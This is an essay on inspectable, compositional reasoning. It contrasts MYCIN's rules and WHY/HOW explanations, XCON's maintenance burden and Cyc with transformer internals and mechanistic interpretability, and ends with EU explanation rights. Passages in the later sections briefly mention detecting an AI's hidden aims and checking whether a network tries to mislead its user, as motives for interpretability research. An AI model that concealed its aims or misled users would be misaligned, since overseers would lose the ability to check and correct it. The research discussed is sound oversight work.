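# Inspectable, compositional reasoning in neural networks and in symbolic AI

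## What is inspectable, compositional reasoning, and how did symbolic programs provide it?

Symbolic artificial intelligence (symbolic AI) builds programs out of explicit, human-readable symbols and rules, which the programs manipulate step by step. It dominated AI research from the 1950s into the 1980s. Most of the AI that people use today, including the language models behind chatbots, consists of neural networks, which are large arrays of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are right. Neural networks do far more than symbolic programs ever did, but nobody writes down their steps in a form that a person could read.

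Symbolic programs offered reasoning that was inspectable and compositional. A system is *inspectable* if a person can read its intermediate steps and check them against what the system actually did. It is *compositional* if its parts keep their roles when recombined, so the parts and their arrangement determine the whole. Arithmetic on paper has both properties. Anyone who knows the digits and the signs can work out (3 + 4) × 2 without having seen it before, and a teacher can read a pupil's written steps to find the line where the pupil went wrong.

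Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), set out the theory behind such programs. In their account, symbols are physical patterns that combine into expressions, and a *physical symbol system* is a machine whose processes create, change, copy and destroy expressions. A single symbol can stand for anything, but the symbols in a complex expression and the relations between them determine what the expression stands for, which is compositionality in the sense above. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", meaning that anything generally intelligent will prove on analysis to be a symbol system, and that people can organize any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. They offered this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. They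 also said that programs are not black boxes, since "we can open them up and look inside."

### A rule in MYCIN

MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, was a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, chiefly of the blood. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) explain in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* why it was needed: a specimen may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but identifying the organism takes 24 to 48 hours or more, and the physician often has to choose a drug before then. MYCIN asked the physician a series of questions on a terminal, then listed the likely organisms and recommended a treatment. Most of its medical knowledge was written as rules, about 200 of them in 1975 and eventually about 500, as van Melle reports in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*.

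Each rule is an if-then statement. Rule 009, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print both in the programming language LISP and in English, concerns the bacterial genus Neisseria:

| | LISP | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If | `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | The gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
| and | `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)` | The morphology of the organism is coccus |
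| then | `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` | Strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity of the organism is Neisseria |

A gram stain is a dye test that sorts most bacteria into two groups, and a coccus is a round bacterium. `CNTXT` stands for the organism under consideration. `SAME` tests whether that organism has a given value for a given property, the function `$AND` joins the two tests, and `CONCLUDE` adds the new finding to the record of the case. LISP makes no distinction between programs and data, which *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives as one of the team's reasons for choosing it. A rule is therefore both executable code and a list that other parts of the program can search.

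The .8 is a certainty factor, an expert's estimate of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The arithmetic can be followed by hand. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes a similar rule whose three conditions hold for some organism with certainties of 1.0, .8 and .6. The program uses the smallest of these, .6, as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplies it by the rule's own factor of .8, which gives the conclusion a certainty of .48.

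All the rules use the same 60 primitive functions, such as `SAME` and `CONCLUDE`. Each function has a template that labels its slots, so a routine searching for rules about Neisseria can find the right slot of `CONCLUDE` to check. Each also has a fragment of English with numbered blanks. The fragment for `GRID` is "the (2) associated with (1) is known". For one rule, the translator fills the second blank with "list of likely pathogens" and the first with "the portal of entry of the organism", a phrase it has built from smaller fragments in the same way. Shortliffe calls the result "somewhat stilted English", but because the programmers described the primitives, one mechanism can translate every rule, including rules added later, without a separate description of each.

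### From a goal to a question

MYCIN selects rules by *backward chaining* rather than running them in a fixed order. It starts from a goal, retrieves the rules that could settle it, and makes each unknown condition in those rules a new goal. If no rule can supply a value, the program prints a question for the physician.

A consultation begins with Rule 092, whose first condition is that some organism requires therapy. The program has no value for this yet, so it retrieves the rules that bear on it. One of them, Rule 090, is that organisms associated with significant disease require therapy. Whether an organism is significant is also unknown, and five more rules bear on that. One of these, Rule 038, is that an organism from a normally sterile site is probably significant. No rule infers the site of a culture, so the program prompts the physician to enter where the specimen came from.

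For laboratory results and other facts that a physician may simply know, the program instead prints the question first and uses its rules only if the answer is "unknown". It also prints a few standard questions about each new patient, culture or organism. It prints every question except these standard ones because a particular rule needs the answer, and a chain of rules leads from that rule back up to Rule 092.

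The program records this search as it goes, in what Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each node of the tree is a goal. It holds the number of any question the program put to reach that goal, the rules it tried, whether each of them succeeded and, for a failed rule, the reason for the failure. If a rule's conditions gave rise to a new goal, the new goal hangs below the node containing that rule. In the sample tree that Scott and colleagues print, the top goal is the identity of ORGANISM-1, for which Rule 009 failed and Rule 003 succeeded. Below it hang the organism's gram stain, which came from question 11, and its category, for which the program tried Rule 037. Below the category hangs one more goal, whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and that is question 15. (The tree marks the gram stain as the condition on which Rule 009 failed. Going by the dialogue that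 accompanies it, this looks like a slip: the organism is gram-negative, as the rule requires, but it is rod-shaped and not round.)

### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanation facility grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the MYCIN team, Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, and the group realized that physicians could use it too if the rule appeared in English. Davis then turned the command into WHY, built the history tree so that a user could repeat WHY up to the top goal, and added HOW.

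Scott and colleagues show both commands at work on question 15. The program asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY instead of answering. The program states how it interpreted the command, then explains that the answer will help determine the category of ORGANISM-1, which is the goal one level up. It then prints Rule 037, separating the conditions that already hold from the one still open. The organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria, many of which live in the gut. The same rule yields weak evidence (.1) that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

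When the physician types WHY again, the program shows the next higher goal. It is determining the category so that it can use Rule 003 to identify the organism. One condition of that rule is already met because the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism also shares two further properties with known members of the category, there is strong evidence (.9) for each of those members as its identity.

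HOW goes down the tree instead of up. The program numbers the lines of its replies, so the physician can type HOW 1.3 to ask where "facultative" came from. The reply cites Rule 027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. When the physician types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and refers to question 11.

According to Davis and colleagues, the functions that ran a MYCIN consultation recorded each of their executions, and the explanation program read that record together with the rules. MYCIN had no separate store of explanations; the Rule 037 that the physician saw was a translation of the code the program was applying at that moment. The record could also explain why something had not happened. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN replied that the only rule for streptococcus, Rule 033, required a round organism, and that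 it had never tried the rule because this condition was already false.

The explanation facility could not read the rule interpreter, the ordinary code that selects and applies rules. Scott and colleagues did not try to make the program examine this code. Instead, they wrote their own knowledge of the interpreter into a set of routines called specialists, each of which could answer one type of question. MYCIN therefore took its explanations of rules from the rules themselves, but its explanations of strategy were only as accurate as the programmers' description. Its developers later found other faults in the explanations, mainly that a rule did not contain the medical reasons for believing it.

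### Four properties that can come apart

The word "transparent", when applied to MYCIN, covers four properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

MYCIN's steps were readable enough that a physician who had never programmed could look at Rule 037 and disagree with it. Davis and colleagues attributed this to medical experts having supplied the rules, using their own concepts and pieces about the size an expert would use in thinking about a case.

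The program's parts were reusable. `SAME` did the same job wherever it occurred, and once the program had an organism's gram stain, every rule that mentioned the stain could use it. Larger parts were reusable too. Van Melle replaced the medical rules with rules from a small part of a car repair manual, and with little effort had a working consultation program for car faults.

People could also edit rules one at a time, because no rule calls another by name. When someone adds a rule, MYCIN files it under the property the rule draws a conclusion about, where backward chaining will find it. Van Melle writes that one could add, delete or change individual rules without drastically affecting overall performance. Rule 037 seems to have changed in this way, because the version in Shortliffe's account requires an aerobic organism and has no condition about hospitals.

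Finally, the trace, or record of the steps by which a system reached an output, was the computation itself. MYCIN's trace consisted of the rules it had run and the values it had stored, so users did not have to trust that the explanation matched the process. Researchers now call the closeness of that match *faithfulness*. MYCIN's explanations were completely faithful with respect to its rules, with the exception already noted for the interpreter.

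A program can have some of these properties without the others. A decision tree, a chart of questions that branches down to an answer, has readable steps and an exact trace, but the same test may appear on many branches, and anyone changing it has to find every copy. A program that printed a suitable textbook paragraph beside each diagnosis would be readable, but the paragraph would not be evidence of how the program reached the diagnosis. Davis and colleagues consider a program that diagnoses by statistics. They write that it could truthfully list the symptoms and the probabilities before and after considering them, but that if the list was long, a physician might not be able to tell what each symptom had contributed.

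### What a transformer computes

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

A neural network uses two kinds of numbers. Training sets the *weights*, which stay fixed while the network runs. The network computes the *activations* separately for each input. Very roughly, the weights correspond to MYCIN's rule base and the activations to its record of one patient.

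For each token in the sequence, the network first looks up a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. This list is the starting state of the *residual stream* at that position. The stream then passes through a series of *layers*, each with two kinds of component:

- *Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, and converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. It then mixes information from those positions in those proportions and adds the mixture to the stream. In a sentence about a nurse who lost her keys, a head could in this way bring information about "nurse" to the position of "her".
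- *Neurons* work at one position at a time. A neuron multiplies each number in the stream by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, which in the plainest version replaces negative totals with zero. What comes out is the neuron's activation, a single number. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the stream, scaled by that activation.

Researchers say that heads and neurons "read from" and "write to" the residual stream, a description that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) did much to establish. These components have no other channel between layers. Each one only adds to the stream, so the stream's final state at any position is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the heads and neurons have added there. A last set of weights converts that sum into a score for each possible next token.

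### Why having every number does not make the steps readable

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and save every activation. The resulting log is a complete and exact record of the computation, whereas MYCIN's trace did not show the workings of its interpreter. Inspection requires more than such a record, because otherwise transformers would be the most inspectable reasoning systems ever built.

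The log doesn't define the numbers it contains. `GRAM` meant the gram stain because a programmer had chosen that meaning before the program ran and attached an English phrase to it. Training sets a transformer's weights without attaching a phrase to anything. The log may show that the 1,407th number in the stream is 0.83 after the twentieth layer, but there is no template for looking up what that number means.

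The log does not divide into steps either. MYCIN tried a handful of rules for each goal and could skip the rest, so the record of a decision was short. A transformer normally puts every token through all of its layers, whatever the text is about, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights. Because all the components of a layer add to the same few thousand numbers, each number is likely to be a sum of many contributions, and nothing marks which contributions belong to a single inference. A network may contain parts that each do one job wherever it is needed, as `SAME` did, but some researchers have argued that networks cannot compose in this way at all, and nobody can settle the question by looking at the list of weights.

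Davis and colleagues had already drawn this distinction for their own program, MYCIN. They argued that its explanations worked because they recapped the program's activity in terms of medical rules rather than the machine's binary operations. MYCIN also ran as binary operations, and a printout of them would have been an accurate record of the consultation but useless to a physician.

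## How readable were symbolic systems in practice, and why did they decline?

A physician could read any rule that MYCIN applied, and the program answered WHY and HOW questions using the rules it had actually run. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, discovered the limits of this readability when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules through GUIDON, a tutoring program he built. The team had assumed that rules from experts would make good teaching material. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) describes his surprise at how little the explanation facility could do for a student.

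### What the rules left out

One rule in MYCIN had puzzled Clancey from the start. It ruled out the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. The wording was clear, but the rule left out the reason, which is that the drug builds up in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Someone who knows the reason can see that the rule should be broken if the infection might kill the child, because stained teeth matter less than survival. MYCIN didn't have the information to work this out.

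Clancey doubted that the experts had held anything back. When he asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they very often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reciting steps they normally used. It was also unclear where a fuller explanation should stop, since the steps behind the tetracycline rule soon involve chemical bonding. He concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it connects a rule to a pattern they already know. To demonstrate this, he described a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection. For a rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis, the program printed that alcoholism gives organisms from the mouth and throat access to the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible. MYCIN lacked the information this required, and its rule base didn't even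 record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The order of the conditions in a rule also mattered. Rule 535 has five: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. MYCIN checked conditions in the order they were listed, so the order determined its questions, even though it makes no logical difference when conditions are joined by "and". The age condition comes before the alcohol condition so that the program does not ask whether a child drinks. The earlier conditions go from general to specific. Because other rules were built the same way, the program narrowed its diagnosis from infection to meningitis, then to bacterial meningitis, and then to particular organisms. Teachers of medicine explain this sort of plan to their students, but no MYCIN rule stated it, so a student could not see it by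 typing WHY.

The order of MYCIN's rules reflected no plan. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It would ask about alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 has a lower number than Rule 543. In one consultation that Clancey prints, the program asks in turn about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcohol, infection in hospital, inflammation of the throat, ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. MYCIN could explain the use of each question, but there was no reasoning behind the sequence for a student to find.

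Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds:

- *Strategic* knowledge is a plan for ordering goals and hypotheses, such as considering common causes of a disease before unusual ones.
- *Structural* knowledge consists of the classifications through which a plan finds the relevant rules, for example which organisms are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.
- *Support* knowledge justifies a rule, as the effect on teeth justifies the tetracycline rule.

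MYCIN allowed meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to try first. One meta-rule, for pelvic abscesses, put rules about one group of bacteria ahead of rules about another, but it did not state the underlying principle that common causes come first. Clancey therefore reorganized the rule base into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which made general strategies and classifications explicit. His team spent many hours consulting the people who wrote the original rules, because the rules alone did not show what each condition was for.

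There were practical reasons for the omissions. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that programs reasoning from basic principles took such small steps that they were usually too slow for large applications. Most *expert systems*, programs like MYCIN that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow task, used ready-made tactics instead. Clancey thought that physicians work in much the same way, diagnosing mainly by loose associations between findings and causes, and using causal theory to check the result or when they find something odd.

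Ten years later, Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, kept the three categories but changed his mind about support knowledge. He had treated a justification as an objective record of why a rule was correct, but now called it a design rationale, which should cite the previous model's shortcomings in use and which people may revise as circumstances change. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and now thought the label should have described them as the team's representations of what three particular doctors knew. He also wrote that whether a system is a "glass box" depends partly on the practices of the people who use it. By that standard, MYCIN's rules were readable mainly to physicians who already knew much of what the rules left out.

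Clancey had also found that making knowledge explicit has drawbacks. One of NEOMYCIN's strategies was to ask a general question before a specific one. Its designers could have replaced this strategy with the exact conditions that make it sensible, such as being in a hurry when a finding is rare. But the program would then have needed more data about each case, and would not have used the strategy in some situations where it might have helped.

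### The cost of keeping rules up to date

Companies wanted expert systems for their results, which were no less useful when the explanations were incomplete. Writing and maintaining the rules was a more serious problem, as the history of XCON shows. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built XCON, first called R1, for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers chose from hundreds of components, so most orders were one of a kind. XCON checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where everything should go. Digital had tried and failed to do this with conventional software.

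The rule counts below come from *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981), *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | After corrections by experts |
| June 1980 | about 500 | After a complete rewrite |
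| December 1980 | about 850 | After new abilities and fixes |
| 1984 | 2,500 | In use for all VAX-11 computers made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

McDermott guessed that the prototype had about half the knowledge it needed, but the number of rules then tripled in five months. The experts could not list in advance what they knew, but they noticed missing constraints when they saw the program make mistakes. For two subtasks, they wrongly insisted that they had already told him everything. In late 1979, six experts checked the program's output for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital then put it into regular use, and between May and December 1980 staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly two-fifths of those reports resulted from wrong or missing rules; the rest concerned the component database, errors in the input,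 or misunderstandings by the person reporting.

Adding rules was as easy as advocates of rule-based programming had promised. About 100 new rules let XCON handle customers' special requirements, with virtually no change to the old ones. But McDermott found that piecemeal additions left the rule base convoluted and harder to understand. The 1980 rewrite removed about 150 rules just by cutting redundancy, generalizing and simplifying.

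The way the programming language chose between rules may have contributed. If two rules fitted a situation and one matched all the facts the other did plus more, the more specific rule ran. A new rule could therefore take over some of an old rule's work even though neither rule referred to the other, and someone could not tell this from reading the old rule.

XCON needed constant maintenance because Digital kept changing its products. Digital estimated that 40 to 50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year (Wright, 1993). With 6,200 rules, that comes to roughly a dozen rule changes every working day. Polit, who worked at Digital, thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. According to Soloway and colleagues, by 1987 XCON still performed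 satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

XCON was still a commercial success. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a teaching page, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy, saving an estimated $25 million a year. Savings that large could pay for a permanent maintenance group, but I doubt many other narrow tasks saved enough to do so.

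### Brittleness, and the attempt to write down common sense

Expert systems also tended to fail just outside the cases their designers had foreseen, a weakness known as *brittleness*. Clancey gives the example of a form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*. People normally caught it by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley, but one year freak winds carried the fungus to the San Francisco Bay Area, causing infections there. A physician could fit these cases to what was already known about how the disease spreads, but MYCIN had only its rules and could not reason about the mechanism behind them. Bobrow and colleagues add that expert systems often gave no indication of where their knowledge ended.

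Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give programs everyday knowledge to fall back on in such cases. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1986) presented common sense as the way to overcome "brittleness and knowledge acquisition bottlenecks". They planned to have staff write down, in logic, things too obvious for any expert to mention, until Cyc knew enough to learn much of the rest by reading. In a 2025 obituary of the project, Yuxi Liu estimates that it took about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million to produce about 30 million assertions, and says that Cyc did not achieve the general intelligence Lenat had hoped for.

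The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted this kind of trouble in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people recognize what matters in a situation through skills they have never put into rules, and that any rule written to capture such a skill needs further rules about when it applies. The tetracycline rule, for example, has an unwritten exception for a child in mortal danger. His objection is much weaker against a system that learns from examples, since nobody has to write the skill down.

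Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, gave a more general explanation in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He read AI's history as showing that building in human knowledge helps at first but later holds back progress, and that general methods that can use ever more computing power overtake it. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 won largely by searching through explicit moves and positions, so Sutton's argument counts against hand-written knowledge but leaves open whether a symbolic system could get its knowledge another way.

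### Would an equally capable symbolic system have been readable?

A symbolic system that could do what today's networks do might have been unreadable too. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 1a3orn (2023) argues that networks are hard to read mainly because of what they learn from. Human writing covers everything that exists and much that does not, so a model that predicts it well has to represent all of that somehow. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any machine-learning model as good as a transformer at predicting text would also be very hard to interpret at first.

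Steven Byrnes extended the argument to hand-written programs in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (2025). He asks whether a fact such as "tires are usually black" would appear in the source code. If it does, the code must also cover tires of other colors, muddy tires and everything else, and it becomes inscrutable because the world is complicated. If it does not, the code must be a learning algorithm that will pick up the fact. That algorithm might be short and clear, like the one that trained GPT-3, but this would not make what it learns readable.

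*Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) supports the argument by citing Shane Legg's proof that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. The proof rules out a short program that predicts everything well, but it does not show that a long program must be unreadable, since a telephone directory is long and irregular and anyone can still read any line of it.

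Whether the lines would be readable depends partly on their labels. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, takes a small causal model in which the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a sidewalk wet and slippery. If random strings replace the words, the program runs exactly as before but no longer looks readable. Drew McDermott (not the builder of XCON) recommended a similar test in 1976, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes in *Truly Part of You*. The test is to rename the symbol STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 and see whether you still admire the program.

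I think this objection is weaker against MYCIN than against a symbolic system that learns its own symbols. In every consultation, a physician looked at the stained specimen and typed in the result, which tied the symbol `GRAM` to the world. But even hand-written labels could change meaning. Clancey found that "significance" in MYCIN had come to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, while the program went on working correctly. One commenter on Wentworth's post replied that human labelling errors should at least be easier to correct than a completely opaque labelling process. A later reviewer of the post added that size also matters, since a model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one with 5,000, though the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion hardly matters.

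The best reply I have seen to 1a3orn is a comment under the original post. It describes a hypothetical version of ChatGPT written by hand by a large team of programmers, with a chess engine for chess, an algebra package for algebra and a long list of facts. One entry says that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changed this to Canada, penguins would appear in the program's poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. Nobody could read the whole program, but a person could find one part, understand it and change it with a predictable effect everywhere.

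I think this describes what would be worth having, and it does not require anyone to understand the whole system. Judging by XCON, it would be hard to achieve. Its rules were readable one at a time, but people found the collection increasingly difficult to change at 6,200 rules, and a program with ChatGPT's range would need vastly more. The commenter leaves open whether such a program is possible, and suggests that an algorithm might generate the code instead of people. Someone would then have to check that the labels were accurate, for example that the entry labelled "penguin" was about penguins.

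## Why did the wish for readable reasoning outlast symbolic AI?

Researchers kept looking for readable reasoning long after most of them had stopped writing rules by hand. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that used rules, logic, programs or other symbols to explain or constrain neural networks. Rule sets and decision trees were still the most common kind of explanation. But few of the studies tested their explanations on people, so the review is better evidence that researchers want readable reasoning than that it helps readers.

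People want readable reasoning for at least six purposes: to find and repair errors, to predict what a system will do with new inputs, to prove that it has some property, to detect aims that its behavior doesn't reveal, to learn from it, and to justify its decisions to the people they affect. A method can serve one purpose and fail another. A rejected loan applicant needs a short account of her own case, whereas an engineer who has to fix the system may need a long and technical one.

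### Finding errors and their causes

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm never receives an applicant's race. Yet approvals of black applicants have been falling, and in a test with ten apparently equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it penalizes people who were born or once lived in mostly poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call algorithms that can be examined in this way "transparent to inspection".

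In this story, the ten applications reveal the discrimination without anyone looking inside the algorithm. Inspecting the algorithm also shows the cause, so the bank knows what to change. A tester could find the cause from outside by resubmitting an application with a different address, but only if they thought to test the address.

Some errors do not show up in ordinary tests. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The neural networks were the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same records produced a rule that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their risk below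 average. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have sent home people in serious danger. Testing the model on held-back records would not have revealed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern. The team decided against using the neural networks on patients because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that people should not accept such networks and then try to explain them. A common way to explain a network is to fit a simple, readable model to its outputs. Rudin pointed out that if the simple model always agreed with the network, nobody would need the network. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which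 cases those are.

Rudin also denies that a readable model has to be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in the United States use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS can draw on more than 100 pieces of information, but on data from Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant's lawyer can read that list and object to the use of age and sex. Rudin's argument is most convincing for data like this, where each input already has a clear meaning, and no one has found a short list of rules that can do what a language model does.

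### Behavior in situations nobody has tested

The alternative is to read the network after training it. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* compares this to reverse engineering software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a *binary*, the machine instructions that the computer runs. A reverse engineer has only the binary and tries to work back to something like the source code. The corresponding work on networks, called *mechanistic interpretability*, explains their behavior by the computations inside them. A network's weights are like a binary in that they determine exactly what the machine does but carry no names or comments. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because nobody wrote a readable version of the trained network first, and a short one may not exist.

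Researchers did this work partly to predict how models would behave. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's researchers observe that people keep discovering new capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training. They hoped that reverse engineering would explain known safety problems, uncover others, and perhaps help people anticipate problems in models that did not yet exist. testingthewaters, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, concludes that researchers should test explanations on unfamiliar material, such as gibberish, attempts to trick the model, or patterns that it can only learn from the prompt. A simple standard would be whether the explanation predicts the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt.

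It may be impossible to predict the individual outputs of a system that is better than people at its task. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the example of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew what it was searching for, so they could foresee that the moves would tend to lead to winning positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that people would likewise have to verify what a general AI is trying to do, since it would work on problems nobody anticipated and they could not check its behavior in every situation. Inspecting its design might show that it looks for solutions people would consider ethical, even if nobody could say which solution it would find. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the code, but no line of code states what a trained network is aiming at, so finding that out is a research problem.

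A proof would offer more certainty than any number of tests, because it covers every input of a given kind. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) says that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and that being able to inspect the system allows further checks. But proof does not always require a readable system. Stan and colleagues mention solvers, programs that can find the conditions under which a network changes its prediction. A solver can treat the weights as a set of equations and inequalities, even if no one knows what a single neuron stands for. This works if someone can state the property they want to prove in terms of inputs and outputs, for example that a higher income never lowers a credit score. A solver cannot yet check that a system never tries to mislead its user, because someone would first have to find out what in the network counts as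 trying.

Readable reasoning could also teach people something. The Go program AlphaGo astonished experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. According to Stan and colleagues, David Silver, one of its creators, had "no insight" into why it had chosen the move until much later analysis. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) tried to recover this kind of knowledge from AlphaZero, a related program that taught itself chess. They extracted concepts from its activations and picked positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of the positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then did better on further positions involving the same concepts. The study was small, but it directly tested whether people can learn from what researchers find inside a network.

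### The legal right to an explanation

In the European Union, people affected by automated decisions have a legal right to an explanation. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the company had reached its assessment. She learned that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and that her score showed very good credit standing. Since the assessment had led to her rejection, this could hardly be a faithful account of it.

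In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people like CK a genuine right to an explanation. However complex its system is, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data clearly enough for her to contest the decision. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete log of a transformer's activations would fail for the same reason. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

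The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, but CK may not be able to check that it is. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving her the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over about a year, so that she could test the company's account. The Court of Justice did not require this. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

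Provisions in two newer EU laws overlap with the GDPR: the revised Consumer Credit Directive (described in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026) and the AI Act (text in the European Commission's *Article 86*).

| Provision | Decisions it covers | What the person can demand | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Applies since May 2018 |
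| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and a review | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Applies since 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect until December 2027 |

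The uncertainty about Article 86 comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026. The law left Article 86 on its original timetable, as the text on EUR-Lex shows, but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used in areas such as employment and access to essential services. The amending law does not settle whether someone can rely on Article 86 before then. As worded, it also leaves systems already on the market by that date outside the Act until their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for those intended for public authorities.

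Article 86 may also require less than the GDPR does. A bank could comply by describing the role of its credit model and the main elements of a refusal, without explaining how the model arrived at the score. However, the consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the GDPR's meaning of "explanation" carries over to the AI Act.

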